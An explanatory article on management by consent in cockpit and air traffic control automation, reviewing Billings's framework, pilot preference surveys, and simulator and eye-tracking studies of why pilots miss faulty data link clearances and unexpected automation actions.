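# Management by consent in the cockpit and the control room: experiments on when pilots and controllers approve the wrong thing

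## What is management by consent, and what counts as a failure of it?

Under management by consent, an automated system proposes an action but cannot carry it out until a person explicitly approves. Airliners and air traffic control centres use versions of this arrangement, and researchers have tested how well it works with pilots and controllers in simulators. Pilots tend to say that they like to be asked, but that does not show whether they notice a bad proposal before approving it.

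Charles Billings, of NASA's Ames Research Center, established the term "management by consent" in aviation in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). By then, computers could fly most of a route from programmed instructions, and new airliners carried two crew members in the cockpit instead of three. Accident rates had stayed level or fallen, but a number of accidents and incidents seemed to result from how crews and automation worked together. The Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, had complained that nobody had a scientifically based philosophy for deciding which tasks belonged to the pilot and which to the machine, and Billings offered one.

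He started from the premise that the pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the flight and so must really be in command. To command, the pilot must be involved in the operation, and that requires information about it. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which is only possible if it behaves predictably and its next action is visible. Asking for consent serves several of these aims because the pilot takes part in each major step, sees what the automation is about to do, and has a chance to stop it.

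### Consent, exception and full automation

Billings placed the ways of flying an aircraft on a continuum from direct manual control to autonomous operation. Under management by consent, the automation works toward goals the pilot has set, but it needs the pilot's approval before beginning a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, whose computers would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. He knew of no earlier case in aircraft automation.

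Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the flight requires, and does so unless the pilot stops or overrides it. In autonomous operation, or full automation, the system follows its designers' instructions and needs no attention from the crew. Some propeller aircraft, for example, had a device that sensed a failing engine and turned its propeller blades edge-on to the wind to cut the drag. Once a pilot had armed it, the device acted without notice, and several accidents followed when it shut down working engines.

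These arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. The action does not happen under management by consent, but it does under management by exception. Under full automation, the operator cannot stop it, at least in the time available. A distracted pilot therefore causes a delay under consent but may let a mistake through under exception.

Billings remarked that, taken to its logical conclusion, the consent principle could even cover the yaw damper, a device that steadies an aircraft against side-to-side swinging, because pilots of older aircraft could switch it off. But the damper operates when the pilot does nothing, which makes it management by exception. This stricter usage is better for interpreting experiments, since a pilot who has never touched a switch has not approved anything.

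Sheridan and Verplank had already proposed a similar scale of automation levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics later objected that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the original report had never set out to give any. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reprints a ten-level version that it credits to a later work by Sheridan. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers options, at level 3 fewer options, and at level 4 a single suggestion. The upper levels correspond roughly to Billings's terms as follows.

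| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Nearest level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | The machine does not act | 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| Management by exception | The machine acts | 6: the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts |
| Full automation | The machine acts, and the operator cannot prevent it | 7 to 10: the computer acts and then informs the person, and at the top acts without regard to the person |

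Management by consent matches its level closely, but management by exception matches level 6 less well, because level 6 has a veto period before the action and Billings's definition has none. Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, apply his terms to an uncrewed aircraft that must avoid a collision. Under consent, the aircraft requests permission before it manoeuvres. Under exception, it starts the manoeuvre and the operator may intervene afterwards, which falls between levels 6 and 7.

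### The equipment

Air traffic controllers direct flights by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions, such as to change altitude or route. Traditionally, the controller speaks the clearance over the radio and the pilot reads it back. Data link replaces or supplements voice radio with text messages. The clearance appears on a cockpit screen, and the pilot answers by pressing a key.

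In the cockpit, the flight management computer stores the route with its altitude and speed limits, and guides the autopilot along it. Pilots work with it through a small screen and keypad. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that the computer holds a lot of data but can show only a very small part of it at a time. To find an item, a pilot must realise that it matters and then remember which page it is on.

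With autoload, which some researchers call gating, the system transfers a data link clearance straight into the aircraft's automation when the pilot accepts it. This makes a data link clearance a case of management by consent. The clearance usually comes from a human controller, but the pilot's keypress also authorises a machine action, and without it the aircraft stays on its old plan.

Management by consent can also occur in air traffic control. Controllers' software looks ahead for conflicts, which are predicted losses of the required distance between two aircraft, and may propose a resolution advisory, a manoeuvre that would remove the conflict. (Pilots can receive resolution advisories too, from collision-avoidance equipment on board.) The controller may read the advisory and speak the clearance, or may send it by data link with a single input. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National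 Research Council, 1998) describes the single-input option. Strictly, only that option is management by consent. When the controller has to speak the clearance, the software can only make a suggestion, which is level 4 on the scale. The controller's judgement is much the same either way, so experiments with spoken clearances are still useful evidence.

After a controller approves a clearance, a pilot must also approve it. According to the 1998 report, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the clearance incorrectly. The report's panel therefore wanted decisions with uncertain or risky consequences to stay at the lower levels of automation.

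### One descent, from message to manoeuvre

In an invented example, a flight is cruising at 35,000 feet and covering seven nautical miles a minute. The controller wants it to cross a point called BRAVO, 80 miles ahead, at 11,000 feet. That means losing 24,000 feet in a little over eleven minutes, or about 2,100 feet a minute, which an airliner can manage comfortably. But the route stored in the flight management computer still requires the flight to cross ALPHA, ten miles before BRAVO, at or above 20,000 feet. To obey both limits, the aircraft would have to lose its last 9,000 feet in under a minute and a half, which no airliner does in normal operation.

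The controller introduced the fault by overlooking ALPHA when composing the message. A mistyped altitude would have entered the message at the same stage, as would a software miscalculation if the controller was passing on a machine's suggestion. The first chance to catch any of these faults is when the controller rechecks the message.

The message then arrives as text that stays on the screen, so the pilot can reread it and cannot mishear it. The pilot has to check whether the aircraft can fly the clearance and whether it fits the fuel, the weather and the rest of the route. Olson attributes some errors at this step to crews not considering all the available information. In this example, the relevant information is the limit at ALPHA, which may be on a page that nobody has open. A clearance whose content is wrong for the flight is a goal conflict, and this check is the pilot's chance to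 find it before approval.

After the pilot accepts, someone must type the new altitude into the computer unless autoload enters it. According to Olson, wrong entries are a common cause of departures from controllers' instructions. Autoload prevents typing errors, but it also removes an occasion to look at the numbers again. Billings discussed a similar tradeoff for critical landing speeds, which pilots could either enter by hand or merely verify after the computer supplied them. He wrote that verifying takes less time but may be less effective.

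Another kind of fault, an implementation conflict, can occur once the clearance is in the computer. The clearance is acceptable, but the automation carries it out differently from what the pilot expects. For example, Olson notes that some flight management computers respond to a change of landing runway by deleting all the current altitude and speed limits for the descent, because the old limits may no longer apply. Pilots who agreed only to the new runway often miss these deletions, according to Olson, because they check the displays for the changes they expect and do not look for others.

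The automation's current mode can have the same effect, even without a faulty clearance. Near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew of an A320 meant to set a shallow glide path, but in the active autopilot mode their entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

Even a careful pilot cannot catch an implementation conflict before consenting if the display shows the deletions only after the clearance has loaded. Before data link was in general use, Billings recommended that future systems show pilots the consequences of a clearance before they accept it, require active consent before any change to the flight plan, and make it easy to negotiate a single element, such as an altitude, without accepting or refusing the whole clearance.

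The aircraft begins its descent, perhaps many minutes later. The crew or the controller, who watches the flight on radar, can still notice that something is wrong and intervene. These interventions matter a great deal for safety, but they are recoveries from an approval that has already failed. An experiment that recorded only whether the aircraft ended up at the wrong altitude would count these recoveries as successful approvals.

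### Four outcomes of a decision

A proposal is either sound or faulty, and the operator either approves or refuses it.

| | Operator approves | Operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposal | Correct approval | Wrong refusal |
| Faulty proposal | Missed fault | Correct refusal |

Missed faults get most of the attention, but wrong refusals also have consequences. A pilot who refuses a good descent clearance may lose only some fuel and a minute talking to the controller. A controller who refuses a good resolution advisory still has two aircraft converging and has less time to find another solution. How wary an operator should be therefore depends on the task.

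A high approval rate shows very little on its own. Let *f* be the share of proposals that are faulty, *m* the share of faulty proposals that the operator approves, and *w* the share of sound proposals that the operator refuses. The approval rate is then (1 − *f*)(1 − *w*) + *fm*. When faults are rare, *m* hardly affects this rate. Suppose a pilot receives 1,000 proposals, of which ten are faulty. A perfect pilot approves 990. A pilot who approves everything without reading approves 1,000, one percentage point more. A pilot who approves all ten faulty proposals and refuses ten sound ones also approves 990. To find *m*, researchers have to know which proposals were faulty, so they plant the faults themselves, as Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter did in their simulator study of data link clearances.

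### Uninformed approval and automation bias

Billings supported management by consent only if the consent was informed. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory, and he thought this would matter more as "smart" decision-making systems reached the cockpit, because requiring approval was one way to moderate their influence. Olson and Wuennenberg write that informed consent requires enough information and time to judge whether the proposed action is suitable, and that both may be hard to provide when time is short.

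The condition affects what counts as a failure. Suppose a pilot checks a clearance against every limit and the forecast winds, finds it flyable, and accepts it. The tailwind then turns out much stronger than forecast, and the aircraft crosses BRAVO too high. This should not count as a missed fault, because the pilot's approval was informed and the proposal was sound given everything anyone could have known at the time.

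Four pilots might all accept the clearance that conflicts with the limit at ALPHA. The first has a display that gives no access to the limit. The second could find it but has only a few seconds to answer. The third has time to check, and the page is one keypress away, but accepts without looking because the system is usually right. The fourth opens the page, sees the limit and gets the arithmetic wrong. All four miss the fault, but the first three approve without being informed, for different reasons, while the fourth has the information and misjudges it.

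Only the third pilot shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) lists it among the problems typically associated with excessive automation, but the definition doesn't limit it to highly automated systems, since someone who must press a key before anything happens can still press it out of habit. The term describes how an operator reached a decision, so a missed fault alone is poor evidence of automation bias. A researcher also needs to know what information was available, how long the operator had, and ideally where the operator looked.

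Uninformed approval is also much more common than the number of missed faults suggests. A pilot who accepts every proposal unread will be right whenever the proposal is sound, which in ordinary flying is nearly always. Each of those decisions goes into the table as a correct approval.

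## Why do pilots want to be asked, and when would they rather not be?

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked airline pilots this question and reported the answers in a conference paper, *"As Long as I'm in Control…"* (1998), and a 2000 journal article, which reports on 206 pilots. Pilots of highly automated aircraft ranked five versions of a future system across 15 scenarios. The versions covered management by consent, management by exception and full automation. Some scenarios involved data link clearances, and others involved free flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and altitudes.

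The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, when workload was high and when the task was not critical.

A ranking shows only the order of a pilot's preferences. A pilot who ranks consent first may prefer it strongly or only slightly to the second choice, and has not had to use either system day to day.

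### What control means to a pilot

Pilots may prefer to be asked because they have had trouble overriding automation, which is their only protection against a bad action under management by exception. Substantial numbers of the pilots said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. Both can be true because an airliner has many automated systems. A pilot might disconnect one by accidentally knocking the controls, but struggle to override another on purpose.

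The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people, shows how bad the second problem can be. The copilot had engaged the go-around mode by mistake, so the autopilot commanded a climb while the pilots were trying to land. On that aircraft, pushing on the control column did not override the autopilot. The pilots did not work out what the autopilot was doing, and the aircraft pitched up until it stalled.

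Olson, citing the 1998 paper, reports that more than 75% of the override problems pilots described concerned reprogramming the automation rather than taking manual control. Taking manual control is often quick, but the pilot loses the automation's help, and pilots cannot do some tasks by hand, such as landing in very poor visibility. The alternative is to give the computer new instructions while the aircraft continues to follow the old ones. Refusing a proposal beforehand can take a single keypress, so on this evidence it is quite reasonable for pilots to want to be asked first.

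Surprises make a weaker case for consent. In the survey, 78.2% of pilots said that automation had surprised them at some time, but that figure doesn't measure how often surprises happen or how dangerous they are. Surprises are a reason to distrust a machine that acts alone, but asking for consent doesn't prevent all of them, because an implementation conflict can surprise a pilot who has just consented.

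Pilots may also want to be asked because they take the blame if something goes wrong. Human-factors researchers use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for the position of a pilot who is responsible for the flight but lacks the authority to take every necessary action. According to Olson, this can happen because the machine physically blocks the pilot, because it is too hard to reprogram, or because its reasoning is too complex for the pilot to judge. Requiring consent helps with the first two problems, since the pilot can object before the machine acts. It does little about the third, because a pilot who cannot assess a proposal has only formal authority over it.

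### What other pilots said about authority

An earlier survey suggests that approval is only part of what pilots mean by control. In *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*, Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1995) questioned 132 volunteers who flew the Airbus A320, the Boeing 747-400 or the Douglas MD-11. Thirteen of the questions used a five-point scale from a fully automated view (1) to a pilot-centred view (5). The average was 3.53, a moderate preference for the pilot-centred view. The pilots were nearly unanimous that they would still be responsible for flying the aircraft in the future (4.9). They also preferred automation that helps to solve problems over automation that solves them by itself, but less strongly (3.86).

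The pilots also ranked eleven qualities, once for good automation and once for trustworthy automation. Dependability came first and predictability second in both rankings. Being subordinate to the pilot came sixth for good automation and eighth for trustworthy automation. These pilots apparently cared more that the automation worked as expected than that it was subordinate to them.

Tenney and colleagues also asked pilots whether each system left them feeling that they were controlling the flight or managing the automation. The systems that gave the strongest feeling of controlling the flight included hydraulic amplification of the pilot's inputs, fly-by-wire controls and the automatic rudder, none of which needs the pilot's approval before acting. Flight planning on the flight management computer was among the systems that felt most like managing automation. Tenney and colleagues suggest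 that this may be an unavoidable drawback of keeping people involved, because a system that needs a lot of interaction draws attention away from the flight. Requiring consent at every step could therefore give pilots more authority but leave them feeling less in control.

The pilots also compared three levels of automation by agreeing or disagreeing with a list of possible benefits and concerns. Some of their average ratings, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), show what they thought they would gain and lose.

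| | Pilot unassisted | Shared between pilot and automation | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: keeps me involved | 4.24 | 4.14 | 3.15 |
| Benefit: reduces workload | 1.88 | 3.42 | 4.08 |
| Benefit: increases safety | 2.25 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Concern: complacency | 2.30 | 3.13 | 3.95 |
| Concern: difficulty detecting system errors | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.71 |

Averaged over all the benefits, shared and autonomous operation both scored 3.79, but autonomous operation raised significantly more concern. This broadly agrees with Olson and Sarter's result, but it measures something different, because "shared" describes who does the work and consent describes who authorises it. Tenney and colleagues had planned to ask about Billings's finer levels, which separate the two, but decided that pilots would find the distinctions too subtle to answer reliably.

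The last row of the table is the most relevant to approval. Pilots expected detecting system errors to be about as hard when they shared the work with the machine as when the machine did all of it. They apparently had reasons for wanting to stay involved other than a better chance of catching the machine's mistakes.

### The price of being asked

Waiting for the pilot's answer can make an action harder to carry out. The invented descent described earlier required about 2,100 feet a minute. If the crew waits three minutes before answering, 59 of the 80 miles remain and the required rate rises to about 2,850 feet a minute. A busy crew may well prefer a system that starts the descent and lets them object.

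Requests for consent are more of a burden when pilots are busy, and they tend to arrive at those times. Automation generally reduces work in cruise, when there is little to do, and adds work during departure and arrival, when route and altitude changes are frequent. Olson uses the common term for this pattern, "clumsy automation".

The volunteers in Tenney and colleagues' study wanted help at similar times. They rated how much automation they had in various situations and how much they would ideally use. They wanted more than they had under high workload, before flight, while taxiing, and for communication and managing tasks, but less during climb, cruise, descent and landing.

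A little arithmetic explains why all three of Olson and Sarter's conditions push the same way. Let *f* again be the share of proposals that are faulty and *m* the share of faulty ones that the pilot approves. Consent then stops a share 1 − *m* of the faults. Suppose that under exception the pilot would stop a share *s* of them in time, that each fault that gets through costs *L*, and that asking costs *c* per proposal in delay and interruption. Leaving wrong refusals aside, consent is worth having if

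*f*(1 − *m* − *s*)*L* > *c*.

Time pressure and workload raise *c*, and low criticality lowers *L*. Either change makes asking harder to justify, so it is sensible for a pilot to switch to management by exception.

But the trade-off also depends on *m* and *s*, which a survey of preferences cannot measure. If ten of 1,000 proposals are faulty, and pilots would refuse six of them under consent and stop three under exception, consent prevents three more faults but interrupts the pilots 1,000 times. If haste makes them approve seven of the ten, consent stops only three and loses its advantage, unless haste also makes them worse at intervening under exception. It probably does, since pilots have to notice the fault either way.

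It is harder to tell what pilots want in an emergency, which is both critical and rushed. Olson and Sarter's result suggests they would want to be asked because the situation is critical, but the time pressure is a reason to let the automation act without asking. Tenney and colleagues found that pilots wanted more automation as conditions moved from normal towards emergency, especially those who flew the 747-400. This is some evidence that the need for help outweighs the wish to be asked, although those pilots were rating how much the automation should do and might still have wanted to approve its actions first.

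Relying on low criticality is also risky, because someone has to recognise it in advance. A change of landing runway can look like a routine edit, even on aircraft where it deletes the limits for the descent.

### Preferences that move with experience

The A320 prevents pilots from exceeding certain flight limits, and they cannot override the protection. The 747-400 only warns its pilots about the limits. Tenney and colleagues asked pilots which approach an automatic system should take in most cases. Higher scores favoured a warning, and 747 pilots averaged 3.45, MD-11 pilots 3.59 and A320 pilots 2.67. Only the A320 pilots, on average, favoured a system that would restrict them. The three groups hardly differed across the thirteen questions as a whole, so the A320 pilots were not simply keener on automation. They may have learned the value of a feature they used every day, or merely become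 used to it.

Air traffic controllers also want to keep a real part in the work, though partly for different reasons. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, found that controllers valued automation that was easy to use, took over boring and standardised tasks, and kept them cognitively challenged. The participants in *User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control* did not want to become the backup to the automation, but they expected automation and workload to increase and safety to decrease. Approving proposals that are nearly always correct might satisfy a demand for authority but still be the kind of work these controllers dislike.

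This reluctance may not come from professional judgement. Bekier, in *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, looked for a "tipping point", the level of automation beyond which people stop accepting it, and found it at the same level in controllers and non-controllers. Experience with automation can also change how much of it people accept. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2017), forty participants trained on a computer-based air traffic control programme and then completed one exercise with automated help and one without. After using the automation, they were less willing to accept high levels of it. A320 pilots, however, were the ones who accepted a restrictive system, and they had experience of it. Pilots' ranking of systems that nobody has used could therefore shift in either direction once they have flown with them.

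### From what pilots prefer to what works

Even a stable preference can be a poor guide to design. Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens argued in 1995 that users may prefer designs that are not best for their performance. *Naive Realism* describes studies of tactical displays for the US Navy in which users strongly preferred realistic displays and predicted that they would do better with them, but did worse. Bailey (1993) concluded in *Performance vs. preference* that only performance tests can ensure that a system will produce acceptable performance.

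Trying a system first does not entirely solve the problem. In *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings*, people's confidence in their accuracy, rated as they worked, predicted their performance better than the ratings they gave afterwards. Olson and Sarter's pilots could give neither kind of rating because the systems they ranked were imaginary.

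None of this shows that pilots are wrong to want to be asked for consent. That depends on what they mean when they give control as the reason. Some may value having the final say for its own sake, or because they will answer for the result, and a performance test cannot refute that. Others may be predicting that they will catch the machine's mistakes if it asks them first, and they could be wrong. The volunteers who answered Tenney and colleagues were not especially confident in pilots. Asked whether system design or pilot performance was the biggest obstacle to total flight safety, they leaned slightly towards pilot performance. When Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, tested pilots on proposed machine actions, the pilots often failed to detect the faults.

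The pilots' answers about overriding are a better basis for design than their rankings, because they describe things that had happened to the pilots. Pilots may misremember, and the counts do not give a rate per flight, but the large share of complaints about reprogramming is a good reason to make it easier. Easier reprogramming would also help under management by consent, since a pilot may discover what is wrong with a proposal only after approving it.

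## What did pilots miss when they had to approve data link clearances?

Olson and Sarter followed their survey with a flight simulator experiment. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while answering a series of clearances, and each descent contained a different fault. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) report that the pilots often missed the faults and so did not refuse the machine's proposed actions or intervene in them.

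The experiment was the basis of Olson's 1999 dissertation, which Sarter supervised. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) say they examined four conditions: the kind of fault, the time pressure on the pilot, whether the display used text or graphics, and whether the aircraft loaded accepted clearances automatically (autoload) or the pilot entered them by hand.

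The display might matter because pilots have to combine several numbers to judge a descent. Olson notes that people often find this harder to do from numbers than from a picture of the same data.

### Faults in the clearance and faults in carrying it out

According to Olson and Sarter, earlier research had not examined whether the kind of fault affects detection. They got the idea from their survey, in which pilots' answers indicated that conflicts between people and automation are about how to do things as well as what to do.

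Olson and Sarter call a goal conflict inappropriate if the clearance breaks another restriction or a regulation, and impossible if it does not fit the aircraft's current state. In an implementation conflict, the automation may do less or more than the pilot expects, or do the task in an unexpected or undesirable way.

| Kind of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal: inappropriate | The clearance is to cross BRAVO at 11,000 feet, but the stored route requires at least 20,000 feet ten miles earlier |
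| Goal: impossible | The clearance is to "descend" to 19,000 feet, but the aircraft is at 17,000 feet |
| Implementation: less than expected | The new route loads, but the autopilot does not follow it because the pilot has not selected the necessary mode |
| Implementation: more than expected | The computer accepts a new landing runway and also deletes the altitude limits for the descent |
| Implementation: unexpected way | The aircraft meets its altitude limit, but stays level for much longer than the pilot expected and then descends steeply |

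The example of a descent to a higher altitude comes from Olson and Sarter, though the figures here are invented. The runway change and the unselected mode come from Olson's account of how such aircraft work. The other two examples are illustrations.

The faults differ in what a pilot must know to catch them. To catch an impossible clearance, the pilot only has to compare it with one number that is always on display. To catch an inappropriate clearance, the pilot may have to find a limit on another page. An implementation conflict is harder still to catch, because the pilot has to know how the automation will respond, which isn't in the message.

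### A descent to a higher altitude

Suppose an aircraft at 17,000 feet receives a message to descend to 19,000 feet, perhaps because the controller mistyped a digit or wrote the message while the aircraft was still higher. The crew cannot comply, because reaching 19,000 feet would mean climbing. The pilot could notice the error by glancing at the current altitude, which is displayed in front of them.

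If the pilot accepts the clearance anyway, autoload sets 19,000 feet as the target and the autopilot begins to climb. Without autoload, the pilot must first set the new altitude by hand and may then notice that it is above the aircraft.

Pilots with autoload were less likely to detect this fault. Olson reports that autoload left them knowing less about the aircraft's current state, so when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong way. For example, some tried to troubleshoot the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty, when the fault was in the clearance they had approved.

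Autoload removed a task that probably made pilots think about the altitude. It did not hide the altitude, so hard-to-find information doesn't explain the missed faults.

The slow recoveries matter because people often treat intervention as a second line of defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots miss three in ten faulty clearances and fail to recover promptly three times in ten. If these failures were unrelated, only nine faulty clearances in 100 would get past both defences. But a pilot who has lost track of the altitude is more likely both to approve the clearance and to misunderstand the climb. If the same pilots fail both times, 30 in 100 get through.

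Olson cites a data link study by Hahn and Hansman, which suggests that automation can free pilots to keep track of the general route and the hazards around it. He does not conclude that automation always makes pilots less aware.

### A runway change that removes the altitude limits

Suppose a controller moves a 757 from one parallel runway to the other during its approach. The pilot agrees, and the flight management computer makes the change but deletes the altitude limits for the descent.

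Olson explains that the designers made it work this way because the computer has no information about why the runway has changed and no way to get it. A new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, so the pilot will want a new descent profile, and the designers assumed that this would always be the case. But when the aircraft is only sidestepping to a parallel runway, the controller still expects it to stay within the old limits.

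In the invented descent described earlier, the flight had to cross ALPHA at or above 20,000 feet. After the deletion, the computer might well guide it across ALPHA at 17,000 feet, where the controller may have put another aircraft. A pilot who checks the change will see the correct runway and a route leading to it, and the only sign of trouble will be that some numbers have disappeared.

Olson cites his dissertation as evidence that pilots often miss this deletion. The runway change was therefore probably one of the eight test scenarios, although he does not say so explicitly.

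### Which faults got through

The pilots did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and they most often missed those in which the automation did more than they expected. But only eight scenarios covered all the kinds of fault, so one unusually obscure scenario could account for part of the difference.

Timing may also play a part, since the side effects of a sound clearance may not appear until the pilot has approved it. Some of the missed implementation conflicts may reflect poor monitoring after approval rather than a careless decision to approve. That would reflect better on the pilots but worse on management by consent, because those pilots had no chance to give informed consent.

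It is less clear whether graphics helped. In his dissertation, Olson lists the kind of fault, time pressure and trust as contributors to poor detection, but not the display format. This omission is weak evidence that the format made no difference, since an experiment with thirty pilots could easily fail to detect a modest effect.

Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the flight management computer page with the information they needed still failed to detect the error. He blames the page's poor layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The rest found the error, so opening the right page seems to have helped a lot. But pilots who opened it may already have suspected something, and the figure doesn't cover those who never opened it.

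### Why extra actions are hard to catch

Olson and Sarter used the pilots' performance and their spoken accounts of what they were thinking to explain why they missed the faults. They attributed the misses to a combination of the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do and the automation's poor feedback about what it was doing.

Olson's model includes two ways of detecting a fault. In expectation-driven detection, the pilot predicts a change, looks where it should appear, and notices if it is missing or wrong. In data-driven detection, something on the display, such as a flashing light or a change of colour, attracts the attention of a pilot who was not looking for it.

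According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved from a general scan of the instruments towards checking for what they expect. This is sensible, because the cockpit presents more information than anyone can process in the time available. But a pilot who checks every change they expect after accepting a clearance can still miss unexpected changes that the automation makes.

- If a change is in *E* but not in *A*, the automation has done less than the pilot expected. The pilot looks for the change and finds that it has not happened.
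- If a change is in *A* but not in *E*, the automation has done more than the pilot expected. None of the pilot's checks concerns this change, so the pilot misses it unless the display draws attention to it.

In the runway example, *E* contains the new runway and the route to it, and both are correct. Checking them more carefully wouldn't show the pilot that the altitude limits had gone.

Olson adds that extra actions are common in modern aircraft because many systems are interconnected, so a change in one can change several others. A pilot who does not know all the connections cannot predict these changes.

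Pilots who know about a connection may still fail to apply that knowledge when they need it, a problem human-factors researchers call inert knowledge. Olson reports that this is common with automated systems, especially for actions that pilots rarely perform. A pilot might be able to explain in a classroom that a runway change deletes the altitude limits, then forget to check them during a busy approach. A researcher cannot tell from the missed fault alone whether the pilot never knew about the connection or failed to remember it.

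Expectations may also explain why pilots missed some goal conflicts, though this is conjecture. During a descent, nearly every new altitude is lower than the last, so a pilot could read the word "descend" and skip the simple step of comparing the number with the altimeter.

### Time pressure

The pilots missed more faults when they had less time. Olson cites a review of research on decisions under time pressure, which found that people in a hurry use less information or use it more superficially. They also give more weight to the sources they consider important and tend to stick to one strategy. A hurried pilot will probably still read the clearance, but may not look for a limit on another page.

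Another 757 crashed into mountains near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected clearance for a straight-in approach and had to hurry their preparations. They were trying to fly directly to a point called Rozo, but entered "R" in the flight management computer, which selected a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction from the landing. The aircraft began to turn round, and the crew took almost a minute to realise that it was nearly 180 degrees off course.

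The automation at Cali also did more than its users expected. When the crew changed the route, the cockpit displays automatically dropped some navigation information, which Olson gives as one reason the crew were unsure of their own position and that of nearby points. The crew had typed the instruction themselves rather than approving a machine's proposal, but they had the same difficulty checking what the computer had done with their instruction.

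In the survey, time pressure made pilots more willing to let the automation act without asking them first. The experiment partly supports that preference, because pilots' approval was a weaker safeguard when they were short of time. It does not show that they would have caught more faults by intervening after the automation had acted.

Time pressure may not have the same effect in every task. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), participants judged faces with help from an automated face recognition system. They relied on the system more under high time pressure but did not accept significantly more of its errors. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium and 31.1% under low.

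Those percentages are compatible with a harmful effect of time pressure, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment had little chance of establishing one. Most participants failed to overturn the errors even when they had more time. The tasks also differ in that a pilot may have to search for the evidence, whereas someone comparing faces has it in view. A hurried person might skip that search.

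### Trust and experience

Pilots who had high trust in air traffic control tended to be poor at detecting problems in clearances. This makes sense for goal conflicts, because a pilot who assumes the controller is right has little reason to look for a mistake.

Low trust in the automation also went with poor detection, which is more surprising, because one would expect distrustful pilots to check more carefully. Poor understanding of the automation might cause both, by making pilots distrust it and leaving them less able to predict what it will do. Distrust could also lead pilots to look for the fault in the wrong place, as with those who blamed the autopilot for the unexpected climb.

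These explanations are difficult to choose between because Olson and Sarter do not list trust among the conditions they varied. If pilots came to the experiment with different levels of trust, they may have differed in other ways too. The results do, however, count against the simple advice that pilots should trust automation less. Pilots need to know which of its actions to check, and general suspicion does not help them identify those actions.

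Detection did not improve steadily with experience either. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current type of aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the data link system. Olson suggests that these pilots had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet gained enough experience to replace it. This is plausible, but dividing thirty pilots by experience leaves small groups, so the pattern could be due to chance.

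### Looking at a display without noticing the fault

When a pilot misses a fault, researchers can't tell from the miss alone whether the pilot failed to look or looked and failed to understand. Sarter, Randall Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens investigated this in an eye-tracking experiment published in 2007. While that work was in progress, Mumaw asked in *What's it doing now?* (2000) whether monitoring fails because pilots scan their displays poorly or because they don't know what to expect of the system.

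Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter as the second pilot. The experiment was about monitoring, not consent, but several of its events resembled implementation conflicts. In Mumaw's plan, a runway change before departure deleted the take-off speeds and changed a requirement to cross a point at 9,000 feet to at or above 9,000 feet.

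In another event, entering a change to the cruising altitude put the automation into a different mode, in which the aircraft would not start its descent at the planned point unless the pilot took an extra step (Sarter, 2024, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*). The automation therefore did less than a pilot might expect.

On three occasions, the experimenters showed pilots a mode annunciation that would not normally appear in that situation. Mode annunciations are short labels on the main flight display that name the automation's active modes. Ten to twelve of the pilots looked at the labels each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that the mode was inappropriate.

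The pilots spent an average of 2.5% of their time looking at these labels, and their glances lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. That still amounts to about 225 glances an hour, or an average of one every 16 seconds, though they were probably not evenly spaced. Some pilots missed the false labels because they did not look at them, but many looked and still did not notice the problem.

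Other eye-tracking studies that Sarter reviews found that pilots paid more attention to the labels. Huettig and colleagues reported 4.7% in an Airbus A340 simulator, and Dill and Young found that at least one member of a two-pilot crew looked at them for about 12% of the flight. In another experiment, pilots never looked at about 40% of the 418 recorded mode changes. So it seems that both of Mumaw's explanations are partly right, and that reminding pilots to look more often would address only one of them.

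The false labels were a hard test because they had no effect on how the aircraft flew. Sarter found that pilots strongly preferred to watch the aircraft's actual behaviour, such as its speed and altitude, and the instruments showed nothing wrong there. A pilot who relied on them would have judged the flight correctly at that moment. But this strategy may reveal a real implementation conflict only when the aircraft departs from the plan, which could be many minutes after the pilot approved the change.

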